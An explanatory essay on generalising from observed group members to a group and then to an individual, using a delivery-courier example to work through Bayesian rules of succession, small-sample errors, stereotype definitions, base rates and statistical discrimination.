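# Generalising from observed group members to new individuals, and how news and social media bias the sample

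## Two inferences: from a few members to the group, and from the group to the next member

People often judge a stranger by a group the stranger belongs to, and their view of that group often comes from the few members they have met or heard about. Philosophers study this as induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Statisticians treat it as a sampling problem, and psychologists study it as stereotyping. For example, suppose a customer has had three parcels from the same delivery firm, each brought by a different courier, and all three couriers were late. A fourth parcel is due tomorrow with a courier the customer has never met, and the customer has to decide what to expect.

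Most people would expect another late delivery, and they would reach that conclusion in two steps. They would infer from the three couriers that the firm's couriers are generally late, which is the inference to the group. From that general belief, they would infer that tomorrow's courier will be late, which is the inference to the individual. People combine the two in ordinary talk ("they're always late, so don't wait in"), but either can fail while the other is sound.

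Suppose the three late deliveries all fell in one week of heavy snow, and the firm is punctual for the rest of the year. A customer who concludes that its couriers usually run late has made a poor inference to the group. If the same customer expects the next courier in June to be late, that expectation is bad only because it rests on the earlier conclusion. The second inference is reasonable in itself, since anyone who believed that most of the couriers run late, and knew nothing else about this one, should expect this one to be late.

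Someone can be right about a group and still misjudge its next member. Suppose a customer has seen the firm's complete records and knows that four in five of its couriers arrive late. The tracking app shows the next van at the end of the street an hour early, but the customer goes out anyway, expecting it to be late. This customer has ignored individuating information, the psychologists' term for whatever one knows about a particular person beyond group membership. Another customer, with no tracking app, might treat the next courier's lateness as certain, when the records make it only 80% likely.

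Courts meet the same divide whenever a scientist gives evidence. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) write in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* that "scientists generalize while courts particularize". Research on many people may show whether benzene causes leukaemia, but the jury has to decide whether it caused this plaintiff's. Faigman and his co-authors imagine a woman of thirty-eight with breast cancer who sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. One expert reports research that puts the best age for the test between forty and fifty. Another has treated hundreds of patients, some with histories like hers, and testifies that her doctor should have recommended a mammogram when she was thirty-five. The first expert could be right about women in general without settling her case, and the second could be right about her without showing much about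 women in general. Faigman and colleagues argue that judges should therefore apply different standards of admissibility to the two kinds of testimony.

People without legal training also see a gap between facts about a group and a conclusion about one member. In the Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization*, a critical thinking teacher describes giving a class the well-known puzzle of whether Steve, who is shy and tidy, is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. The teacher wanted them to answer farmer, partly because the United States has far more farmers than librarians and partly because most farmers are men and most librarians are women. The students accepted those facts but were uneasy about using them to judge how likely Steve was to be a farmer.

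*The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap each took the basic form of induction to go directly from past cases to the next one, without needing a generalisation about the group. Sometimes this direct inference is better. If the forecast for tomorrow is more snow, the customer has good reason to expect a fourth late courier, because tomorrow will resemble the other three days, and needs no opinion about the firm. But people do form such opinions, keep them after forgetting the three deliveries, and pass them on to neighbours who have never used the firm. A neighbour who hears only the opinion doesn't know that it snowed on those days. Much everyday induction relies on premises from other people in this way, so it helps to ask separately where a belief about a group came from and what its holder can justifiably infer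 from it.

### Samples, rates and selection

The three couriers are the customer's *sample*, meaning the members of a group, or the events involving them, that an observer has met, read about or seen through some medium. The *base rate* is the true share of the group's members who have a feature, here the share of the firm's couriers who arrive late. The *perceived rate* is the share the observer believes have it. Few people put a number on their perceived rate, but someone who says "they're usually late" is claiming a rate above half, and the firm's records could show that to be wrong.

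A rate describes a particular group, and it is easy to apply it to a different one by mistake. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveys people every year about the parcels they receive. In the 2026 survey, 32% of recipients had had a late arrival in the previous six months, according to EconoTimes' *UK Parcel Recipients Report More Delivery Problems as Ofcom Weighs Rules* (2026), which relays a report in The Independent. That figure is a share of people over half a year, not of deliveries, so a person with one late parcel out of forty counts the same as a person whose only parcel was late. The chance that the next courier will be late is probably a good deal lower than 32%, since carriers in the country handled 4.6 billion parcels in 2025, more than sixty for every resident.

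How well a sample represents a group depends on its size and on how it reached the observer. Huff (1954), in *How to Lie With Statistics*, gives the example of a barrel of beans, some of them red. Counting a handful is enough to estimate the proportion of red beans, assuming that the proportion is about the same throughout the barrel and that the handful is large enough and properly selected. The next section covers the mathematics of sample size. The simplest proper method is to take a random sample, in which every member of the group has the same chance of being included. The delivery firm could put every courier's name in a hat, draw some of them blind, and record whether each of those couriers arrives late. Because lateness doesn't affect whose name is drawn, the sample will contain late and punctual couriers in the same proportions as the firm, apart from differences due to chance.

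By contrast, the owner of a web page about the same firm might post only complaints. Every post may be true, but every courier a reader reads about there has done something wrong, because punctual deliveries never get onto the page. This would be the case whether the firm's couriers were late half the time or once in a thousand deliveries, so three hundred complaints are no better a guide to the rate than three. The reader can learn from the page that late deliveries happen and what they are like for the people who wait in for them, but not how common they are.

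The owner's rule is an example of *selection*, any process that makes a member's chance of reaching the observer depend on the feature the observer is trying to estimate. The owner need not mean to deceive anyone and may simply think praise is dull. A sample can be non-random without being biased in this way. Which three couriers the customer met depended on the customer's address and the delivery dates. If the local depot is much like the others and the dates were ordinary, the three couriers are a small but fair sample. If the dates fell in the week of snow, the timing biased the sample just as a biased editor would. Huff warns that a badly selected sample can be less accurate than an intelligent guess, with nothing in its favour except "a spurious air of scientific precision".

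Real surveys fall somewhere between the hat and the complaints page. For Ofcom's *Measuring user experience of parcel delivery to residential addresses* (2024), a research company collected online answers from 4,048 people aged sixteen or over who had dealt with delivery companies in the previous six months. It then weighted the answers, counting some more than others, so that the mix of ages, sexes, regions, ethnic groups and social grades matched the country's. The sample was not strictly random. People who fill in online surveys may differ from those who don't, perhaps in how often they shop online, and weighting by age or region would not necessarily remove that difference. But satisfied customers could get into the sample as well as angry ones, and the results look nothing like a page of complaints. Ofcom's *Best and worst parcel firms for customer satisfaction revealed* (2025) reported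 average overall satisfaction of 78%, and the 2026 figure was 75%. The people who complain need not be making anything up, since 71% of recipients in the 2026 survey had had a problem within six months. Most recipients had a complaint they could have posted, but most were also satisfied, which a source made up only of complaints could not show.

### Two uses of the word "stereotype"

The belief that "this firm's couriers are late" links a group to a feature. People usually call such a belief a "stereotype" when the group is a nationality, a sex, an ethnic group or a profession. Authors use the word in two ways, and some of the disagreement over whether stereotypes can be accurate is about which use is right.

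In everyday speech, calling something a stereotype condemns it, and Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, includes the grounds for condemnation in the definition. He defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group, held in a way that makes it "largely, though not entirely, immune to counterevidence". In his example, Jim has had some experience with a few Finnish-Americans and comes to think of Finnish-Americans as dishonest. When he later meets one who seems honest, he either refuses to believe it or allows an exception and keeps his general view. Blum contrasts Jim with someone who grows up believing that people from the American Midwest are unfriendly, travels there, finds them much like people anywhere else, and drops the belief at once. That belief was false and its holder never had good grounds for it, but Blum does not count it as a stereotype because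 the person gave it up when faced with counterevidence.

Jim reasons as the courier customer does, but about a different group. Blum doubts that many stereotypes start the way Jim's did. People have different experiences of any given group, so stereotypes formed from private encounters should vary from person to person, yet the familiar ones are shared across a whole society. Blum concludes that people mostly absorb them from the surrounding culture. This is a good argument against the idea that everyone generalises from their own acquaintances, but it is weaker where people's samples overlap. Millions of people who follow the same news have, in effect, met the same few members of a group, and each of them could separately generalise from those members to the same belief.

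The other use of the word is neutral. In *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, Stegenga (2024) counts any belief or assertion that a group of people has a certain feature as a stereotype, such as "Canadians are nice". Sentences like this are called generics, and they attribute a feature to members of a group without saying how many have it. This makes them hard to refute, since one rude Canadian does not show that Canadians aren't nice. It also allows some generics to be true when very few members have the feature, as with "Mosquitos carry malaria". Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, uses this point against definitions like Blum's. If stereotypes are often generics, and generics about people are sometimes true, then falsity cannot be part of what makes something a stereotype. Blum does not call the neutral use a mistake, but he prefers his own because it clearly separates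 generalisations that people have good reason to accept from those they don't.

Beeghly uses Nguyen v. INS, a case the United States Supreme Court decided in 2001, to show how the choice can matter. The law at issue made it harder for an unmarried American father than for an unmarried American mother to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. The government defended the difference partly by arguing that mothers are more likely to form close bonds with their children. Justice Kennedy, in the majority, thought this was plainly correct and wrote, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor, dissenting, replied that a stereotype may be supported by evidence, and even hold for most individuals, yet still be an impermissible basis for a law. Even if the two justices had agreed on every statistic about parents, they would have differed over whether an accurate belief about fathers as a group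 settled how the law could treat a particular father. Kennedy's use of the word "stereotype" made that question easy to overlook.

Here "stereotype" has a neutral sense: a belief that links a social group to a feature and that people use to judge the group's members. This leaves open whether the belief is true and whether its holder would give it up in the face of evidence. Psychologists have tried to measure both, and a definition that settled them in advance would leave nothing to measure. The neutral sense also fits the two inferences. In a later book, Beeghly distinguishes stereotyping a group, which is characterising it as a whole, from stereotyping an individual, which is judging that person by group membership. Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026) of that book objects that on so broad a definition everybody has experienced being stereotyped, which makes it harder to explain why some people's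 testimony about its wrongs should carry special weight. This is a serious difficulty for Beeghly's moral theory, which relies on such testimony, but it matters less for an account of how the beliefs arise and when they justify a prediction.

The customer waiting for the fourth parcel still has three questions to answer. How much can the customer infer about all the firm's couriers from three late ones, or thirty? What can the customer infer about the courier now on the way from a belief about the firm, however well founded? And what happens to both answers if the customer heard about those couriers only because they were late?

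## How much a few observed members can show

All three couriers in the customer's sample were late, but the fourth may still be on time. At a firm where 70% of couriers run late, a customer who meets three of them will find all three late about a third of the time. Even at a firm where only 30% run late, this will happen to roughly one customer in forty. Three deliveries are too few to tell which kind of firm this is. In Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, the customer considers every possible rate at once. The customer starts with how plausible each rate seemed before the first delivery, then shifts belief towards the rates that would have made the observed deliveries likely.

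### Estimating the chance for the next member

Let θ be the firm's base rate of late couriers. Statisticians call the customer's beliefs about θ before any delivery the *prior*. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. Beta(a, b) gives each value of θ a plausibility proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and has an average of a/(a + b).

If the customer knew θ, the chance of meeting a particular run of n couriers, k of them late, would be θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Bayes's theorem tells the customer to multiply the prior by this chance. The product is proportional to θ^(k + a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(n − k + b − 1), which is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The probability that the next courier is late is the average of this new distribution:

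(k + a)/(n + a + b)

The numbers a and b therefore have the same effect as if the customer had already met a + b couriers, a of them late and b punctual, before the first real one arrived.

When a and b are both 1, the prior is flat, meaning that every rate starts out equally plausible, and the formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and for three late couriers out of three it gives 4/5, or 0.80. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Critics ridiculed the calculation because anyone who knows some astronomy has better grounds for expecting the sun than a count of mornings. Laplace himself recognised that the rule does not suit cases where background knowledge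 makes a general law plausible, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*.

A firm has a limited number of couriers, and a customer may never meet the same one twice. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad worked through the equivalent problem of drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. According to Zabell, Broad got the same answer as Laplace, however many balls the urn held. Three late couriers are therefore equally good evidence about the next one whether the firm has 50 couriers or 5,000.

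The size of the firm does matter to the claim that every courier there runs late. With a flat prior, if all n couriers observed were late, the probability of that claim is (n + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of couriers at the firm. For three late couriers at a firm of 500, it is 4/501, or less than 1%. The customer can be 80% confident that tomorrow's courier will be late and over 99% confident that "they're always late" is false, if "they" means every courier at the firm.

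### Exchangeability

The formula uses only the number of couriers who came and the number who were late, not their order or anything else that distinguishes them. This is legitimate only if the customer regards the couriers as *exchangeable*, which means that any two sequences with the same numbers of late and punctual couriers are equally probable. Under the flat prior, for example, the chance of three late couriers followed by a punctual one is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and the chance of late, punctual, late, late is the same, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

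At an unfamiliar firm, each late courier is evidence about the firm's rate of lateness, so the chance that the next will be late rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one late courier and to 3/4 after two. Exchangeable couriers are therefore not independent, unlike tosses of a coin known to be fair, where a run of heads doesn't change the chance of another.

Critics of Laplace had asked why observing the world should be like drawing balls from an urn. Zabell credits the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson with answering in 1924 that the comparison holds to the extent that the observer judges the cases exchangeable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved that anyone who judges an endless series of cases exchangeable reasons as if each were an independent draw at a fixed but unknown rate, with a prior over that rate. So the derivation above needs no assumption about the couriers beyond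 exchangeability and the choice of prior.

Whether cases are exchangeable depends on the situation and is easy to misjudge. Three couriers in a week of snow are not exchangeable with one in June, and neither are couriers whom the customer knows only from a page of complaints. Observations can also repeat one another. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee imagine someone learning how strong beer is from four glasses: two of Victoria Bitter at 4.6% alcohol, one of Tooheys New, also at 4.6%, and one of Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. Four independent draws would be good evidence that beers generally contain between 4% and 5%. But the second Victoria Bitter only repeats the first, Tooheys New is another lager, and all of these beers are Australian and sold in similar places. The drinker therefore has only one or two independent observations, and shouldn't be too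 surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

The three couriers might likewise amount to a single observation of the firm if they all came from one depot with a badly planned route. Laplace's rule would then give a 2/3 chance, instead of 4/5, that a courier from another depot is late.

### The same three couriers under different priors

Suppose three customers have each had three couriers from a delivery firm, all of them late. The first knows nothing about delivery firms and starts from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The second has used many firms and found about 20% of couriers late at each, so she starts from Beta(20, 80), which puts a new firm's rate between roughly 12% and 28%. The third thinks that the couriers at any one firm are nearly all alike, perhaps because they all wait for the same morning lorry, but doesn't know whether this firm's are late or punctual. Beta(0.1, 0.1) fits that belief,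 because most of its weight is close to 0 or close to 1.

| What the customer expected | Prior | Before any courier | 1 late out of 1 | 3 late out of 3 | 30 late out of 30 | 3 late, then 1 punctual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| A firm like others, with 20% late | Beta(20, 80) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Couriers nearly all alike | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.74 |

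All of them applied the formula correctly to the same deliveries, yet their estimates for the fourth courier are 0.80, 0.22 and 0.97. The formula is a weighted average of the rate in the sample and the rate the customer expected beforehand, and the sample has a weight of n/(n + a + b). With three couriers, that weight is 60% under the flat prior, 3% for the customer who expected a firm like the others, and 94% for the customer who expected the couriers to be alike.

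A few cases therefore deserve a lot of weight when the members of each such group are nearly alike, and very little when every such group contains much the same mixture. This largely answers a question from John Stuart Mill, quoted by Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*: "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", when in others a vast number of instances is not? One sample of a chemical element is enough to show whether the element conducts electricity, because chemists have good reason to think all samples of it behave alike. One blue bird is weaker evidence about its species' colour, because colour varies within some species and not others.

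In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane treated uniformity more directly by giving the hypothesis that all cases are alike its own probability and spreading the rest evenly over the other possible rates. Wagenmakers and his co-authors work through the version in which that hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2. If all three couriers seen so far were late, the probability that every courier at the firm runs late would be 4/5, and the probability that the next one does would be 0.96. A single punctual courier would refute the hypothesis and leave the customer with Laplace's rule. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, had already recognised in 1847 that for someone who expects uniform laws, a first instance may provide "as strong a presumption as many instances would do".

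With enough observations the prior hardly matters. If the customers had each seen 1,000 couriers, 300 of them late, all their estimates would be 0.29 or 0.30. But few people know a thousand members of any group they have opinions about.

After thirty late couriers in a row, the customer who expected 20% still estimates only 0.38, which looks stubborn. Such a run would be extraordinarily unlikely at any firm with a rate near 20%, so the customer ought to doubt that delivery firms resemble one another as closely as Beta(20, 80) implies. To do that, the customer has to treat the prior itself as something to learn about.

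### Learning how uniform groups are

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the whole bag is black. One marble would be poor evidence by itself, but the earlier bags support the more general belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this kind of belief an *overhypothesis*.

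A hierarchical Bayesian model learns such beliefs by estimating at two levels. At the lower level, it estimates the rate in each group, as the customer does for one firm. At the upper level, it uses all the groups to estimate the prior, including the average rate across groups and a quantity α that measures how mixed each group tends to be. For a feature that each member either has or lacks, α is the sum a + b in the formula above. It was 100 for the customer who expected every firm to have about 20% late, and 0.2 for the one who expected the couriers to be alike. If the groups observed so far have each been nearly uniform, the estimate of α is small, and observing one member of a new group strongly affects the estimate of that group's rate.

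Kemp and his co-authors tested the model on invented data about twenty tribes, with twenty observed members of each. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the other half. In every tribe, between 10% and 40% of members were obese. When the model then received one brown, obese member of a new tribe, it estimated that 99% of the tribe was brown. It predicted that most of the tribe was obese only after receiving many more obese members. A version of the model with a fixed prior estimated 75% for both features, because it could not use what the other tribes had in common.

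In the simulations with 64 marbles, the model's confidence that bags were uniform was highest when it had two marbles from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags gave it no information about uniformity, because that requires comparing at least two marbles from the same bag. Similarly, someone who has met exactly one person from each of many countries may have learned how much countries differ, but has no evidence about how much people within a country differ.

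These results show that a learner could come to expect uniformity through ordinary statistical inference, but not that people do it this way. Some evidence from children supports the idea that they do. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment in which Smith and others spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of four new kinds of object. The children saw two examples of each kind, which matched in shape but differed in colour, texture and size. When the experimenters then showed them one object of a fifth kind and asked for another like it, the children picked the object of the same shape 70% of the time, which children that age do not normally do. Children who handled the same objects without hearing their names did not apply the pattern to new kinds. The model would predict this only if those children failed to realise which objects belonged together.

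### How far people generalise from one, three and twenty cases

The simulated tribes imitate an experiment in which Nisbett and colleagues asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. Most of the students had never taken a college statistics course. In this scenario they encountered a new bird, the shreeble, which was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree; a man of the Barratos tribe, who was brown and obese; and a rare element, floridium, which burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. For each property, the students estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or samples of floridium would share it, and gave their reasons. Some students read about one case of each, others about three and others about twenty, and every case had the property.

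The numbers below show how many students justified their estimates by saying that such things are all alike, how many said that they vary, and the average estimate across all three sample sizes. The remaining students gave other reasons.

| Property | Said they are alike | Said they vary | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 6 | 94% |
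| Barratos are brown | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 19 | 84% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 22 | 81% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 31 | 58% |

For floridium and for the tribe's skin colour, the most common estimate was 100% even from a single case, so larger samples could hardly raise the estimates. For obesity, the estimates rose clearly with sample size. They also rose for blue shreebles, but that increase could easily have been due to chance. Students who had seen twenty cases of obesity or of the shreebles' properties still generalised less than students who had seen only one brown man or one piece of floridium. Of the ten students who complained that a sample was too small, nine were referring to obesity or the shreebles.

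This pattern fits the formula. Nisbett and colleagues conclude that people have a rough intuitive grasp of the law of large numbers, the principle that the rate in a random sample tends to get closer to the true rate as the sample grows. People also seem to know when they need to apply it. But the story didn't say that the Barratos all had the same skin colour. The students assumed it, and that assumption would be false of many real populations. Someone who expects a group to be uniform can reason sensibly from a single case and still be badly wrong if the group actually varies.

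### Misjudging small samples

People handle sample size much less well in other settings. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (2013) describe a tendency to expect even a small sample to closely resemble the population it came from. They asked psychologists to imagine that an experiment on twenty people had produced a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero, and to estimate the chance that ten more people would give a significant result when analysed on their own. The typical answer was about 85%. The true figure is a little under half, even if the effect is exactly as large as it first appeared, because an effect of that size would average about 1.58 standard errors in a group of ten, below the 1.64 needed for significance in this test.

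In another of their puzzles, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another has about 15, and people have to say which records more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital records about twice as many, because ten boys out of fifteen is much more likely to happen by chance than 28 out of 45. Only 20% of the undergraduates who first answered the question got it right. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* reports that 18 of 44 scientists did, while 23 thought the hospitals would be about equal. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, gave 100 people with backgrounds in science or social science a quiz with six items on sample size, and a fifth of them got all six wrong.

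*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the experiments on how people revise their beliefs and finds that participants, on the whole, infer too little from what they observe, even when the sample is small. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) offers a way to reconcile this with the findings above, in which people make too much of a few cases. It argues that people know which direction evidence points but are unsure how far to revise their beliefs, so they revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. The paper reports this pattern in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets.

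Suppose a customer knows that a courier is equally likely to come from either of two firms, and that 55% of couriers are late at one and 45% at the other. If the courier is late, the probability that they come from the less punctual firm should rise only from 50% to 55%, but people would tend to estimate more than that. If the rates were 90% and 10%, the probability should rise to 90%, and people would tend to estimate less than that.

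People's errors may also depend on whether they are judging a group or predicting what its next member will do. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information and asked them about either an underlying state or a future outcome. Participants reacted too little to the information when judging the state and too much when forecasting the outcome. If this also holds for groups, people may be too slow to conclude that a courier firm is unpunctual, yet too quick to expect its next courier to be late.

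Whether people take account of chance and sample size also depends on the subject matter. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, summarise earlier work in which the great majority of answers did so when a problem involved something like a lottery. Slightly more than half did for sport and exam results, but only about a quarter did for personal impressions. In one problem from Nisbett and colleagues, a student called David is choosing between two colleges. His friends at a small college like it and his friends at an Ivy League university have many complaints, but David prefers the university after spending a day at each. 74% of readers advised him to choose the university, trusting a day's impressions over his friends' much longer experience.

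The figure fell to 56% among other readers, who learned that David had chosen what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil on a list. The random method made his sample better, but it also reminded people that he had seen only a sample. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett found that people can generalise even from a case they know to be atypical.

### Seeing other groups as more uniform

The formula implies that people will generalise more from one member of another group than from one member of their own if they think the other group's members are more alike. Quattrone and Jones tested this in 1980 at two New Jersey universities, Princeton and Rutgers. As Nisbett and colleagues describe the experiment, students watched videotapes of a young man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, or whether to listen to rock or classical music. Half the viewers at each university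 believed he was at Princeton and half believed he was at Rutgers. They then estimated how many of 100 participants in the same study had made each choice. His choice affected their estimates more when they thought he was from the other university.

Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 Michigan students, using Michigan and Ohio State as the two universities. The difference was about the same size but, with fewer participants, only marginally significant. They also asked some students beforehand to list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university they would be judging. Those students generalised more from the man on the tape, and most of the increase came from students judging Michigan. Thinking about what their fellow students had in common apparently made their own university seem less varied.

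According to Guinote (2002), the tendency to see other groups as less varied than one's own is a consistent finding, "although not universal". The perception may sometimes be partly accurate. Guinote set up groups with more and less power and had observers rate them. The results suggested that members of the powerful groups differed more from one another and, if so, people with less power would be right to see the powerful as varied.

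People can also come to see another group as uniform because they know fewer of its members. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups have some feature. Someone who has met three members of the first group has a 37% chance of having seen no variation, either because all three had the feature or because none did. If they have met twenty members of the second group, the chance of having seen no variation there is less than one in a thousand. They may therefore sincerely report that the members of the first group were all the same and those of the second were not, even though the two groups are equally mixed.

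## From the group's rate to a judgement about one person

Someone who knows a group's exact base rate must still work out what it implies for one member. Suppose that 2% of the couriers at firm A steal parcels, and 0.5% of those at firm B do. Firm A's couriers are four times as likely to be thieves, which is a good reason to send valuables with firm B. But 98% of firm A's couriers don't steal, so a customer who assumes that a particular one is a thief will nearly always be wrong. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give the example of Florida, which has a reputation for being full of old people. People over 65 are more common there than in the rest of the United States, but they make up only about 17% of the population, so a guess that a particular Floridian is elderly will usually be wrong.

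### Adding evidence about the person

Now suppose that a parcel goes missing on a courier's round, and that this happens ten times as often to thieves as to honest couriers. Bayes's theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the courier is a thief, divided by its probability if the courier is honest. Here it is 10. For a courier from firm A, the odds of being a thief start at 2:98, or 1:49, and rise to 10:49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17%. For a courier from firm B, the odds rise from 1:199 to 10:199, a probability of 10/209, or about 5%.

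Counting couriers gives the same answer. Of 10,000 couriers at firm A, 200 are thieves and 9,800 are honest. If half the thieves and one in twenty of the honest couriers lose a parcel in a given month, 100 thieves and 490 honest couriers lose one. Thieves are then 17% of the couriers who lose a parcel.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability of theft, firm A | Probability of theft, firm B |
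|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 17% | 5% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 83% |

Which firm a courier works for changes the probability that he is a thief most, in percentage points, when the evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. With no evidence, both couriers are almost certainly honest, and with enough evidence, both are probably thieves. Two missing parcels would have a combined likelihood ratio of 100 only if each were independent evidence. If both vanished from a van with a broken lock, the second adds little to the first.

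### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

If the two firms employ equal numbers of couriers, firm A employs 80% of the thieves. Someone who hears that "80% of courier thieves work for firm A" could easily become suspicious of everybody there, although the chance that any given one of them is a thief is still 2%. Stegenga writes the share of a group that has a feature as P(F|G), the probability of the feature given the group, and the share of people with the feature who belong to the group as P(G|F). Treating these two shares as equal is a fallacy. Every American president must be a natural-born citizen, so P(citizen | president) is 1, but P(president | citizen) is tiny.

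P(G|F) also depends on the sizes of the groups. If firm B had ten times as many couriers as firm A, firm A would employ only 29% of the thieves, even though its couriers would still be four times as likely to steal. The same mistake can make people see a difference where there is none. For example, if 80% of a firm's couriers are men, the fact that eight of its ten best couriers are men is no evidence that men make better couriers.

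Stegenga argues that people confuse different probabilities when they hear generics such as "Canadians are nice". A speaker may mean only that a feature is more common in one group than in another, but a listener may think that most of the first group has it.

### When the group stops mattering

Some evidence makes group membership irrelevant, as when the tracking app shows that the van has come early. Statisticians say that such evidence *screens off* the group, meaning that learning the group doesn't change the probability for anyone who already has the evidence.

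Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) give the example of a charity that invites medical professionals to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses. The charity is likely to invite doctors and unlikely to invite nurses. Since doctors are more often men, a man is more likely to be invited than a woman if we know only their sex. But a female doctor is exactly as likely to be invited as a male doctor, because sex mattered only as a clue to profession.

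Even when there is strong evidence about a person, the group's rate can still be relevant. Cao (2018) asked whether a man or a woman, each of whom had performed surgery, was more likely to be a doctor. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics* points out that not everyone who performs surgery is a doctor. Some doubt therefore remains about both people, and the larger number of male doctors is still relevant. "Judge the individual, not the group" is sound statistical advice in the charity case, but following it in the surgery case means giving up some accuracy. Whether to do so is a moral question as well as a statistical one.

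### Which group to use

A courier at firm A also works from a particular depot, has a certain number of years' experience, and travels by van or by bicycle. Couriers grouped by any of these traits may have a different rate of lateness, and choosing which rate to apply to the individual is the *reference class problem*. A common answer is to use the narrowest group with good figures, because its members resemble the courier most closely. But figures for narrow groups are often poor or missing. Suppose 30% of firm A's couriers are late, and 10% of the city's bicycle couriers are. These figures do not determine the rate for firm A's bicycle couriers, who could all be late if there are only a few of them.

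When a narrow group has only a little data, the formula from the previous section can combine that data with the broad group's rate, which serves as the prior. Suppose the customer gives the firm's 30% as much weight as twenty observed couriers, so the prior is Beta(6, 14), and then learns that both of the bicycle couriers seen so far were late. The estimate for the next one is (2 + 6)/(2 + 20), or 36%. If 40 out of 50 had been late, it would be 66%, and the firm's overall rate would matter much less. The right weight for the broad rate depends on how much such subgroups usually differ from the whole, and the customer may have to guess.

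British pupils faced this problem when the pandemic led the government to cancel the A-level exams, which largely decide university admission. According to the Prindle Institute, the exams regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If a school's record predicted that at least one pupil in a class would fail, the lowest-ranked pupil got a failing grade, however well the teacher expected that pupil to do. Ofqual had reason not to rely on the teachers' grades, which were 12% higher than the previous year's results. But the Prindle Institute's teacher imagines four friends at a school with a poor record who had spent two years studying together as nobody there had done before. The school's record would not have predicted their grades, and there would have been no past results for pupils who had studied as they did.

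An employer who judges people only on their own characteristics is probably still generalising from groups. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, ask whether a test score is a characteristic of the person or just assigns the person to the group of people with that score. It seems to do only the second, because a score of 70 is informative to an employer only because of how other people who scored about 70 have turned out.

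### Estimating ability from a score

Employers often have to estimate a quantity, such as how productive an applicant will be, instead of a yes-or-no feature. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who does this by combining an applicant's test score with the average of the applicant's group. Economists call the resulting difference in treatment *statistical discrimination*, as opposed to discrimination that comes from disliking a group. In Aigner and Cain's version, each score is the applicant's true ability plus a random error, and both ability and error follow a bell curve. The best estimate of ability is then

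estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × individual score

where r is the score's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If abilities within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have one of 5, r is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 10, r is 0.5.

Suppose two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50.

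| Reliability of the score | Estimate, group averaging 60 | Estimate, group averaging 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 60 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |

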